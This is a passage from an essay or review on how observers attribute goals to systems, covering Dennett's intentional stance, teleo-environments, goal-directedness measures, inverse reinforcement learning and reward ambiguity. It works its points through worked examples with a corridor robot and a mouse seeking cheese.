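Bennett's test also shows how a goal can help pick out acts. Running, climbing and hiding in a hole may have no muscle movement in common, but all can get an animal away from a leopard. An observer could group them by that result without first recognising any of them as an escape. However, the observer also has to know what the animal registers. If the animal stays still while a leopard approaches, it may not have noticed the leopard, or it may not have the goal of getting away. To decide which, the observer has to test what else the animal notices and wants, so the circle between beliefs and desires remains. Bennett admits that he probably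 did not get the details right, but says the structure matters more.

### A scientist who knows no psychology

McGregor and Chrisley ask whether someone who knew only physics would have reason to invent the concept of goals. They imagine an "ultra-scientist" who has no idea what it means to want or believe something. She studies a blob one centimetre across. In each trial, a ball rolls down a rugged slope and, within five seconds, falls through one of two chutes ten centimetres apart. In over 90 per cent of trials, the blob is under that chute by the time the ball falls through it. She also knows the blob's maximum speed, but nothing about how it works.

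She wants to predict which side of a line between the chutes the blob will be on after three seconds. If the line is halfway between them, each chute is five centimetres from it. A blob that never exceeds two centimetres a second can move at most four centimetres in the last two seconds. So to be under the left chute by the end, it must already be left of the line after three seconds.

McGregor and Chrisley call this *temporal interpolation*, because it fills in the middle from the start and the expected end. They show that it can work even if each regularity sometimes fails. Suppose half the release settings normally send the ball left and half send it right, the ball goes the expected way 99 per cent of the time, and the blob ends up under the ball's chute 90 per cent of the time. The probability that the setting is left-hand and the blob goes right is at most 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11. The blob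 therefore goes left in at least (0.5 − 0.11) ÷ 0.5 = 78 per cent of the trials with left-hand settings.

So far, the scientist has used something like a goal but nothing like a belief. McGregor and Chrisley then put the slope inside a lead-lined box in a vacuum. The box closes after the ball's release, and a magnetic field diverts the ball from chute 1 to chute 2. The diversion cannot affect the blob, so the blob should head for chute 1, as it would have without the field. The scientist therefore predicts that it will go to the wrong chute. She reasons that it will do what would have brought it under the ball in a normal trial, much as we expect a person to do what would achieve her goal if her beliefs were true.

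This largely avoids the circle between acts and goals, because the scientist predicts positions and does not need to say that the blob is "looking for" anything. But the experiment gives her the blob as a single object and records which chute the ball uses. She also uses the end state only because it is simpler to describe than the long list of release settings. McGregor and Chrisley say she would not need the goal if she could see a simple pattern in the settings.

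Their conditions may also be too broad. Suppose a rock is rolling down a rugged slope that ends in a platform, and someone pulls the platform away. Until the rock reaches the edge, it moves just as it would have if the platform were still there. If we could best predict its position by reasoning back from where such rocks usually end up, we could say that it acts as if it wanted to reach the platform and falsely believed the platform was there. McGregor and Chrisley claim only to have found something that *resembles* beliefs and goals, and they deliberately leave open whether the system really has any. This makes the rock less of a problem for their account, but it also means that they haven't explained when a goal is more than a convenient way to describe a system.

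### Are the goals real?

On an instrumentalist reading of Dennett, saying that a system has goals is just a useful way of predicting what it does. His early work encourages this reading. According to beim Graben, Dennett wrote that his definition requires only that we can predict such systems by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, not that they really have these. On a realist reading, a system really has goals because the pattern in its behaviour is real. *Real Patterns* gives more support to this reading, though at the end Dennett declines to choose between the two labels.

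Dennett calls his position "mild realism", to distinguish it from Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are structures in the brain. Fodor would say that behaviour fits our talk of beliefs because it is the noisy result of these structures, much as the printed bars are the noisy result of a simple program. Dennett answers with a second set of frames. He made these by scattering black dots around five centres, with no sharp edges, and then repeatedly changing all the dots in a small window to the colour most of them already had. The result looks much like the bars, although no part of the process specified bars. Neat patterns in behaviour could similarly come from a brain that contains no equally neat structures.

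Dennett describes Richard Rorty as holding that the pattern exists only in the eyes of those who see it. He asks how Rorty would then distinguish everyday psychology from astrology, since nobody has got rich by betting on astrological predictions, though people have by selling them. This is a good reply to the claim that any popular way of talking is as good as any other, but it does not show that only one description of a person's goals can be right.

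Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which measure the same thing on different scales. Dennett thinks the rivals can disagree more deeply. Two observers, Brown and Jones, might both predict Ella's behaviour well over many years, yet differ about which of her acts fit the pattern and which are noise. One day, Brown might expect her to order steak and Jones lobster. At least one of them will be wrong that day, but they may still predict her equally well over the long run. Dennett says that no deeper fact would then settle which of them had described her real beliefs.

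The choice between these readings matters most when behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system has a goal. Butlin holds that a system that perfectly copied the behaviour of DQN, which learned to play Atari games, would not share DQN's goals, because the copy learned only by imitation. On Dennett's account, the copy apparently would share them, since the intentional stance predicts both systems equally well. For Fodor, the answer would depend on what was inside the two systems.

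### New conditions

In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, jbkjr concludes from Dennett that no observer-independent fact makes a system an agent, although how well the intentional stance predicts the system for a given observer is objective. He adds that once we perfectly understand how a system works inside, it stops looking like an agent, or at least the stance becomes only one of several ways to model it. The claim that it stops looking like an agent goes further than Dennett, who thinks the Martians would be missing something however well they understood us.

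The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, agreed that the stance explains how people think about agents, but denied that it could support arguments about dangerous AI. People who make those arguments claim that a system might do something new and disastrous after its release, and usually explain this by calling it an agent with the wrong goal. If being an agent means only that the stance predicts the system's behaviour, we need a reason to expect the stance to keep working, because all the evidence comes from situations in which no disaster happened. Shah thought the argument would need something else, such as facts about the system's mechanism, trends in how systems behave, or the kinds of solution that training tends to favour.

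In reply, jbkjr said that we could also require the intentional stance to predict the system's behaviour in new conditions. A model that did this would have to reflect the real causes of the behaviour, so we would need assumptions about the system's design and training. He saw these assumptions as additions to the stance, while Shah thought that the predictions would have to come from the assumptions themselves.

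They agree that successful prediction so far is not enough, and this seems right. Suppose one robot goes to the socket by detecting it, and another by following a stored list of motor commands. After a thousand successful trips in the same corridor, we can predict both equally well by assuming that they have the goal of charging. If someone then moves the socket from cell 5 to cell 6, the second robot will still stop in cell 5. We could have known this from its program, but not from another thousand trips under the old conditions.

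Success in varied conditions is better evidence that a system has a goal. Dennett notes that a simple thermostat could just as well control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it differently. He then imagines giving it eyes, ears, knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. As it gains ways to detect and respond to its surroundings, its internal states fit fewer other jobs, and it becomes more likely to detect a change and adjust. If such a system had kept many different houses warm, we would have some reason to expect it to keep a new one warm, but less reason to expect it to cope with conditions unlike any it had met.

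## Can every system be described as pursuing some goal?

An observer attributes to Dennett's lectern a desire to stay where it is because they already know that it will not move. The same method works for many other systems. McGregor and colleagues have proved that every system with inputs and outputs behaves as if it were pursuing some goal. If the system is deterministic, an observer can even choose a goal for which its behaviour is better than any other.

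### Environments with a success signal

The observer starts with the system's whole policy and imagines an environment that takes in the system's outputs and sends inputs back. At each step the environment also emits a signal, either "success" or "nothing", that the system cannot receive. McGregor and colleagues call this kind of environment a *teleo-environment*, from the Greek *telos* (end or purpose).

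A teleo-environment represents what the observer supposes the system believes about its surroundings and wants from them, so it need not resemble the system's actual surroundings. For the corridor robot, one teleo-environment might have a working socket in cell 5 and emit success when the battery is full. Another might have no socket and emit success when the lamp comes on.

A policy's score in a teleo-environment is the probability that success occurs at least once. Later successes add nothing. If π is the system's policy, ε is the teleo-environment and S is this probability, then π is optimal for ε when

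S(π′, ε) ≤ S(π, ε) for every policy π′

In that case, the observer can consistently describe the system as a perfectly rational agent with those beliefs and that goal.

### A goal for every behaviour

McGregor and colleagues describe a "doom environment" in which success never occurs. Every policy scores zero there, so every policy is optimal, including a stone's. Every system can therefore be interpreted as pursuing a goal optimally, but knowing that goal would not help anyone predict what the system does.

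A goal is more informative if it makes the system's policy the *only* optimal one, because anyone who knew the goal could then work out the behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that such a goal exists exactly when the policy is deterministic, meaning it involves no chance.

Program B, which sends the corridor robot on the same trip whatever its inputs, illustrates half of the proof. Its moves are right, right, right, stay, stay, left, left, left, and we can suppose it then stays in cell 2 for good. The observer imagines an environment that emits success with probability 3/4 at every step, as long as the robot has made only these moves. After any other move, the environment turns into the doom environment.

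Program B has endless chances of success, so its probability of succeeding eventually is 1. A robot that first departs from these moves at move *k* has only *k* chances, and succeeds with probability

1 − (1/4)ᵏ

If the robot goes left at the start, the probability is 0.75. If it reaches the socket and then continues to cell 6, it has departed from program B at move 4, and the probability is about 0.996. Any departure leaves the probability below 1, so program B is the only optimal policy. The chance element is necessary because, if the robot's success were already certain partway through, all later moves would be equally good and many policies would tie.

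Programs A and C respond to the battery and the lamp, so their environments must also produce every possible reading and penalise a wrong response to each. The proof needs the whole policy because all three programs fit the corridor log. From the log alone, an observer could construct an environment in which the recorded moves were optimal, but could not tell which program produced them.

For the other half of the proof, suppose the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to make the trip. Its probability of success is the average of the probabilities for always going and never going. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the coin gives 0.7, which is worse than always going. If they are equal, all three policies do equally well. A policy that involves chance can therefore be optimal, but it is never the only optimal policy.

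This argument assumes that the system could have had any policy. McGregor and colleagues also consider a driver with no memory who wants to leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits. If he turns off at each exit with probability *p*, he succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)*p*. This is highest when *p* is 1/2, so tossing a coin at each exit is the only optimal policy for a driver without memory.

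### What optimality cannot show

McGregor and colleagues call their result, in a sense, a "no-go theorem". Every system's behaviour is optimal for some goal, so checking for optimality cannot identify which systems are agents. Every deterministic system also passes the stricter test of being uniquely optimal for some goal.

Requiring the attributed beliefs to change sensibly over time does not help either. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any exchange of outputs and inputs the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, but the system has to reason as if it had not yet succeeded, because its remaining moves matter only in that case. The environment constructed for program B easily meets this requirement. After three moves to the right, it becomes an environment that requires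 the remaining moves.

"Make exactly these moves" is a *trivial goal*, one that an observer can construct to fit any behaviour. The theorem does not show that trivial goals are as good as others. To write down the environment for program B, we list B's moves and then add the rule about success. The description of the goal is therefore longer than the description of the behaviour, so by Dennett's test it picks out no real pattern. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such a goal would often, if ever, be a useful explanation, but admit that their framework cannot rank one goal above another. They suspect that limits on memory and computation, like the driver's, may help with this.

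### Comparing agents with devices

*Agents and Devices* ranks explanations by how probable they make the observed behaviour. An "agent" explanation gives a goal and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best moves towards it. A "device" explanation gives a rule for responding to inputs. If both types of explanation are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

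where *G* is the average probability that the candidate goals give to the behaviour, and *D* is the same average for the candidate rules. Both averages can give some candidates more weight than others.

The averaging makes trivial goals harmless. The corridor robot's first five moves were right, right, right, stay and stay. With three options at each move, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible goals of the form "make exactly these moves". One predicts the log perfectly and the rest fail, so with equal weights their average is 1/243, no better than assuming random movement. Suppose the goals are instead to go straight to a particular cell and stay there, with one goal for each of seven cells. "Cell 5" also predicts the five moves perfectly and the other six fail, but the average is now 1/7, about 35 times as high.

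The paper tests the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. There are four candidate goals, one for each balloon. A device responds only to what is directly in front of it and which way it last moved. There are 24 such situations and four possible responses to each, which gives 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) deterministic rules. Agents and devices can both make occasional errors.

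| Behaviour | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Going round in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaching a distant balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient trip is better evidence of an agent than the direct one, because the balloon was hard to reach and few simple rules would have led there. The result for random movement means much less, because the method compares only two explanations, and guessing each move at random would have predicted the movement better than either.

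In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon but turned towards another before reaching it. The device explanation was better when the method assumed a single goal throughout, but the agent explanation was far better when the method allowed occasional changes of goal. In allowing these changes, the method in effect divided the trajectory into episodes while working out the goal of each, though it was given the triangle and its moves to begin with.

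These results depend heavily on which goals and rules are candidates. For example, the four candidate goals did not include avoiding walls, though one might attribute that goal to the triangle that turned at walls. The paper also describes a version that includes every goal and every rule that a computer program can express, each with weight 2^(−ℓ), where *ℓ* is the program's length in bits. This gives long trivial goals very little weight, so nobody has to exclude them.

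In this version, however, a device's program can contain a general-purpose planner and a goal for it, so any agent can be redescribed as a device by adding a fixed amount of code. The odds in favour of an agent therefore can't rise above a fixed limit, however long the observer watches. Penalising programs that take a long time to run weakens this effect, but the agent explanation isn't penalised for the time spent planning, so everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, the paper suggests doubling the penalty for the length of a goal, though someone has to choose how large this correction should be.

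McGregor and colleagues say that their theorem calls this approach into question, and it does if the aim is to discover a separate class of systems that are agents. But the probability in *Agents and Devices* is explicitly subjective, and it measures which type of description works better for an observer with certain assumptions. Two descriptions can fit the same behaviour and still differ greatly in how well they fit it.

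### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott and colleagues take one goal at a time and measure how much better it predicts a system's decisions than random guessing would. They state the goal as a utility function *U*, which gives a number to each outcome. For a single decision in situation *s*, they assume that the probability of choosing option *d* is

P(d | s) ∝ exp(β × E[U | d, s])

where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of that option. The number *β* represents how reliably the system pursues the goal. At zero its choices are random, and as *β* grows it almost always chooses the best option. This form adds as little as possible to the assumption that the system achieves a certain average utility.

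They then use the value of *β* that best predicts what the system really does. With *n* options at each decision, the score is

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log P(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

where the sum covers all the decisions and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness".

In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best value of *β* is log 2, which makes the predicted probability of going towards the cheese 0.8. Using natural logarithms, the score is

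0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score can instead be made negative when a system does worse than chance.

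Trivial goals are a problem here too, because if the utility can depend on the system's own moves, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for the goal of making whatever moves it makes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer choose which variables the utility depends on, and leaving the moves out. They mention penalising complicated utilities as an alternative.

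In the corridor, leaving the moves out of the utility does not rule out the trivial goal. If the utility can depend on the cell and the time, we can reward the robot for being in cell 3 at moment 2, in cell 4 at moment 3 and so on, which amounts to the same goal. Letting the utility depend only on the cell rules this out, but it also makes charging hard to express as a goal. A reward for being in cell 5 explains why the robot went there but not why it left. To test fairly whether the robot's goal is charging, the observer has to include the battery level, and so must have thought of it beforehand.

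MacDermott and colleagues accept that a score may be misleadingly low if nobody measured the variable that mattered. They therefore treat a score as evidence from the chosen variables, and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. The corridor log alone would not be enough to calculate a score, because the method also requires running other policies in the same environment.

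### Black holes and cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse with a black hole in place of the cheese. The mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it goes, so moving randomly gets it there as well as any other movement would. They argue that whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how we set up the model.

This is a good objection to any test that looks only for optimal behaviour, since every policy is optimal here, as in the doom environment. But MacDermott and colleagues' formula can deal with it. If left and right have the same expected utility, the predicted probability of each is 1/2 for every value of *β*, which is no better than guessing, so the score is 0. The score is also 0 in another of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases, where a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none. They reply that 0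 is also the highest score available in that grid, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed. They are equal, but because none of them provides any evidence.

Their cheese-craving stone is a more awkward case. It cannot move, so it scores 0 if staying put is its only listed option. But a careless modeller might list both "stay" and "move" as options and assign a higher utility to the stone's present position. The stone would then always "choose" to stay, and would score 0.69. The formula doesn't prevent this mistake, so the modeller has to know what the stone could have done.

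### How fine is the goal?

A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or any food. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how we can distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition, and doubt that there is a general answer.

More varied trials can distinguish particular pairs of goals. Suppose that in half the trials the mouse has cheese on one side and nothing on the other, and always goes to the cheese. In the other half, there is cheese on one side and bread on the other, and the mouse goes each way equally often. The goal "any food" scores 0.69 in the first half and 0 in the second, an average of about 0.35. For the goal "cheese", a single value of *β* must be used for both halves. The mouse goes to the cheese in 75 per cent of trials overall, so "cheese" scores only about 0.13, which is correctly lower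 than the score for "any food".

However, nobody can run a trial for every condition one might add. Without a penalty for complexity, the measure also tends to favour detailed goals. When the observer does not know the goal, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score among the candidates, and adding a more detailed candidate can never lower it.

Their own experiment shows the effect. On a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff and a gusty wind, they enlarged the rewarded area in steps. As the area grew, more policies did well at the true reward, so the best policies scored lower for it. But the score for the best-fitting utility stayed high, because the policies headed for the nearest rewarded squares and looked as if they were aiming only at those. Weighting goals by their length, as in *Agents and Devices*, would reduce this bias towards narrow goals, but the weights depend on the language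 used to state the goals.

The measure also does not reliably distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. If the mouse's choices affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, its score for getting the cheese is at least as high as its score for relieving its hunger.

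### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard then put two mice in the grid. Each can smell the cheese and observe what the other decides. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop, and the usual way of calculating probabilities from a causal diagram no longer works. Methods from game theory can handle some of these cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Even if one mouse moves first, the second has to judge whether a rival that walks away from the cheese is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

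An observer who knows both mice's policies can avoid much of this difficulty by measuring one mouse and treating the other as part of its surroundings, like the wind in the grid with the cliff. The diagram has no loop if the mice take turns, and if they move at the same instant, neither can respond to the other's move.

This solution fails if the second mouse would change its policy whenever the first changed its own, because we could then not compare the first mouse's options in fixed surroundings. The first mouse may also act on beliefs about what the second believes about it, which are very hard to model. These are serious practical limits, but as Rajcic and Søgaard say, failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

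### Whether the measurements are objective

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They do not think looking inside the system would help, because different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance.

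This experiment is weak evidence that goals leave no trace inside a system. Rajcic and Søgaard admit that the programs they used may explain the result. An observer could presumably also have identified each network's task by giving it some examples to sort. On Butlin's account, a network that has only learned to sort examples has no goals.

Their broader conclusion is partly right. A score depends on the variables, the available options, the candidate goals and the conditions of the trials, none of which the formula specifies. If we allow every goal, all deterministic systems get the highest possible score. So there is no single answer to how goal-directed a system is that doesn't depend on these choices.

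But anyone who repeats the calculation for the mouse with the same choices will get 0.19, so the answer need not be a matter of opinion. New trials can also show that some choices are better than others. The rock in Kenton and colleagues' example may perfectly fit the goal of blocking its pipe, but it no longer fits that goal once someone widens the pipe.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. They would prefer to put artificial agents in realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence, without assuming that the agents have internal goals. That would give an observer many more trajectories, and might reveal dangerous behaviour nobody had thought to look for. But to report that a simulated mouse persisted, the observer still has to say whether it kept looking for cheese,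 for food or for a way out of the grid.

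## How far does behaviour determine which goal a system has?

MacDermott and colleagues' score measures how well one proposed goal predicts a system's behaviour. An observer who has no goal to propose must infer one from the behaviour. Machine learning researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*, and they represent the goal as a *reward function*, which gives the value of each state or action as a number. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible.

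### Working back to a reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied systems that move between states, where the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. A reward *t* steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and described the set of all reward functions that would make it optimal. A reward function belongs to this set if the system could never gain by departing from its policy for one step and then returning to it. The set always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, along with many others.

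Economists reached the same problem independently, because they wanted to infer people's preferences from their decisions over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. Researchers inferred what Danish car owners wanted from their behaviour under the high tax, then calculated how the owners would respond to a lower one. Any reward function that fitted past purchases would be enough to predict future ones if the tax never changed, but two functions that fit the past equally well may give different predictions under a new tax.

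Psychologists have proposed that people solve a similar problem whenever they watch each other. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) suggest that a viewer expects an agent to take a fairly efficient route to its goal, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the route. Schachner and Carey later used this account to explain how viewers interpret movements with no visible purpose.

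To calculate how probable the actions are under each goal, the viewer needs a *planner*, an assumed procedure by which the agent turns a goal into behaviour. Baker and colleagues' planner makes occasional mistakes, but the better an action serves the goal, the more likely the planner is to choose it. The viewer also needs a list of possible goals and an estimate of how probable each was beforehand. The rule then gives a definite answer, but a different planner or list may change that answer.

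### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose a robot is either at a charging socket or away from it, and at each step it can stay where it is or move to the other place. It receives a reward of 1 for every step it begins at the socket, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best policy is to go to the socket and stay there.

We can now give each state *s* any number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for going from *s* to *s′* by action *a* as follows:

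R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential shaping*. With a potential of 10 at the socket and 0 away from it, the rewards are:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Away, stays away | 0 | 0 |
| Away, goes to the socket | 0 | 9 |
| At the socket, stays | 1 | 0 |
| At the socket, leaves | 1 | −9 |

The original reward is given for being at the socket, while the shaped reward is given for arriving, with a penalty for leaving and nothing for staying. The two rewards lead to the same behaviour, although they sound like different goals. Under the original reward, staying at the socket for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while leaving and coming straight back is worth 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1. Under the shaped reward, staying is worth 0, and leaving and coming back is worth −9 + 0.9 × 9 = −0.9. The excursion lowers the total by 0.9 in both cases. Over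 any whole route, the terms added by shaping cancel except for minus the potential of the starting state, which the robot cannot change.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Neither does multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the rewards may change which policies are optimal.

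If the rewards in the table's two columns lead to the same choices in every environment, it seems reasonable to treat them as two ways of writing down one goal. Within a single environment, though, rewards can differ in ways that clearly matter and still produce the same behaviour. For example, the robot might value a second socket in a locked room five times as highly as the first, but nothing it does will show this while the door stays locked.

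### When the planner is unknown

So far, the observer has known how the system turns its reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat a planner *p* as any function that takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy π. A pair (*p*, *R*) is *compatible* with π if *p*(*R*) = π. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume she already knows the environment and the whole policy.

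Program A sends the corridor robot to the socket when its battery is low. At least three quite different pairs are compatible with it:

- The robot wants a charged battery and plans rationally.
- The robot wants a flat battery and always does what is worst for that goal.
- The robot wants nothing, and its planner returns program A whatever the reward.

If the rational pair is (p, R), the anti-rational pair is (−p, −R), where −p responds to each reward as p would respond to its negative, so both pairs produce the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that every policy is compatible with every reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns that policy. Knowing everything the robot would do in its environment therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

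Preferring the simplest pair gives us little reason to choose "wants a charged battery and plans rationally" over the fixed-response pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The rational pair is much shorter than a table of responses to every possible input, but the fixed-response pair doesn't require such a table. Running any compatible pair produces the policy, so the shortest description of the policy is at most slightly longer than that of the pair. To describe the fixed-response pair, we only have to add an instruction to ignore the reward. For example, we can describe its policy as "do whatever a rational robot that wanted a charged battery would do" and add that the robot does this by reflex and wants nothing.

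The anti-rational pair is also nearly as simple as the rational one, since it adds only two minus signs. For people, Armstrong and Mindermann expect the pair that matches our ordinary judgements to be more complex than the fixed-response pair, because it has to separate people's wants from their biases and mistakes. They do not claim a complete proof, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right pair was the shortest. They argue that their conclusion holds for any reasonable language, though nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

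Researchers usually assume that people are rational apart from random errors, but even this leaves some doubt about the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) compares two explanations of why a person does not always choose the same thing in the same situation. Economists say that she always picks what is best for her at that moment, but has passing tastes that the observer cannot see. The usual model in machine learning gives her a small bonus for varying her choices. With suitable settings, both make the probability of a choice proportional to the exponential of its long-run value, much as in MacDermott and colleagues' formula, so no record of her situations and choices could distinguish them. This hardly affects the inference about her reward, which is the same in both. Treating systematic mistakes as random causes larger errors. If someone plans only a day ahead,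 an observer who makes this assumption will take her repeated failures to save money as evidence that she doesn't want savings. Some researchers infer biases and preferences together, but they have to decide beforehand which biases are possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that no observation could supply. They note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

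The argument is convincing for an observer who has nothing but the policy, but its consequences vary with the pair. For a robot, the rational and anti-rational pairs may differ only in wording, since an engineer who writes "minimise the cost" and one who writes "maximise minus the cost" have written the same program. For a person, the difference matters a great deal, because a machine that tried to help her by maximising −R would bring about what she least wanted. The fixed-response pair raises a real question even about machines. It resembles the copy of DQN, which Butlin said had no goals because of how it had learned. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has no evidence about how a system learned.

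### One goal or two in the corridor

An observer who settles on a planner still has to decide how many goals to look for. The corridor log is short enough to work through completely. The robot occupied cells 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, so it made eight moves, counting a stay as a move. Suppose its goal is always to be in one particular cell, and that the probability of each move is proportional to

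exp(2 × reduction in distance to the goal)

When the robot is away from its goal, it moves closer with probability 0.867, stays where it is with probability 0.117 and moves further away with probability 0.016. When it is at its goal, it stays there with probability 0.787 and moves in each direction with probability 0.107.

In the first five steps, the system moved right three times and stayed put twice. The moves to the right are equally likely whether the goal is cell 5 or cell 6. The two stays have a probability of 0.787² = 0.62 if the goal is cell 5, but only 0.117² = 0.014 if it is cell 6. The five steps together are therefore about 45 times as likely if the goal is cell 5.

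The return trip ruins this explanation. If cell 5 is the goal throughout, the probability of all eight moves is

0.867³ × 0.787² × 0.107 × 0.016² ≈ 0.000011

and every other single cell does worse. If the goal is cell 5 for five moves and cell 2 for the last three, the probability is

0.867³ × 0.787² × 0.867³ ≈ 0.26

which is about 24,000 times as high.

Adding boundaries usually improves the fit, since an observer could give every move its own goal, so each boundary needs a penalty. Suppose the goal changes with probability 0.1 at each of the seven gaps between moves, and that the new goal is equally likely to be any of the six other cells. The single-goal explanation then scores 0.9⁷ × 0.000011, or about 0.000005. The two-episode explanation scores 0.9⁶ × 0.1 × 1/6 × 0.26, or about 0.0023, and is favoured by about 450 to 1.

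But perhaps the robot had no goal and simply followed a list of eight commands. With three possible commands at each step, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 lists, including some that would drive it into an end wall. If each list is equally likely, the recorded one has a probability of 1/6,561. For a fair comparison, the calculation for each account that mentions goals must also include the probability of choosing its first goal from the seven cells.

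| Account of the log | Probability |
|---|---|
| Goal is cell 5 throughout | 0.0000007 |
| Script without a purpose | 0.00015 |
| Goal is cell 5, then cell 2 | 0.00033 |

The eight moves favour the script over the single goal by about 200 to 1, but they favour the two episodes over the script by about 2 to 1. An observer who treats the log as one episode should therefore conclude that the robot probably wasn't trying to reach any cell. If she allows one boundary, the same moves slightly favour the view that it was. How she segments the log can determine whether the system seems to have a goal, as well as which goal it seems to have.

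The table compares particular accounts. We can also add up the probabilities for every possible goal and every possible sequence of goals. The script is then favoured by about 74 to 1 over a goal that never changes, but goals that can change are favoured by about 12 to 1 over the script. This is partly because a goal of reaching cell 0 or cell 1 explains the return trip exactly as well as a goal of reaching cell 2. The log ends as the robot reaches cell 2, so we can't tell whether the robot would have stopped there.

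These results depend on numbers that the observer cannot estimate from eight moves. If the goal changes with probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, the script is favoured over "cell 5, then cell 2" by about 2.6 to 1. The observer would need many more logs to estimate how often the robot changes its goal.

The boundary also depends on which goals the observer allows. Suppose the goal is to be in cell 2 with a full battery, and the two stays at the socket are just enough to fill it. Every move, including the stays, is then progress, and the probability of the log without any boundary is about 0.39, which is higher than for the two episodes. From a record of cells alone, the observer cannot tell whether the robot went to the socket and then changed goals, or made a single trip to charge and return.

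### Finding boundaries and goals together

*Agents and Devices* allowed a triangle's goal to change occasionally, and so divided its path into parts while inferring its goals. Baker and colleagues had earlier used the same idea to model how human viewers infer goals. They told 16 viewers to expect intelligent aliens, each moving towards a goal. The aliens were small circles on a grid of 17 by 9 squares, with three marked goals, A, B and C, and a wall that sometimes had a gap. The film paused at certain points for the viewers to rate how likely each goal was.

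The researchers compared these ratings with four models. One assumed a single fixed goal, another allowed the goal to change after any move, and a third kept the final goal fixed but allowed a stop on the way. The simplest used only the last move, taking the goal to be whatever the alien had moved towards. In a second experiment, 16 people saw the whole path first, then rated which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point.

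| Model | Correlation with ratings during the movement | Correlation with ratings made afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Fixed goal with a possible stop | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The model with changing goals did best both times, though only slightly better than judging by the last move. The difference appeared mainly when the wall had a gap. In some films, the alien walked round the wall although the gap offered a short cut to B. Its latest moves then fitted A and B equally well, but viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because an alien on its way to B would have gone through the gap. If its next step was clearly towards B, they switched to B. The changing-goal model did the same, since it takes earlier moves into account but can infer that the goal has changed.

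The fixed-goal models did badly in the second experiment because they assign one goal to the whole path, whereas viewers attributed different goals to the alien at different points. Viewers were in effect dividing the path into episodes by what the alien seemed to want. But the experimenters had marked the possible goals and told viewers that the aliens generally moved towards them, so the experiments show how people choose among a few given goals, not how they find the candidates.

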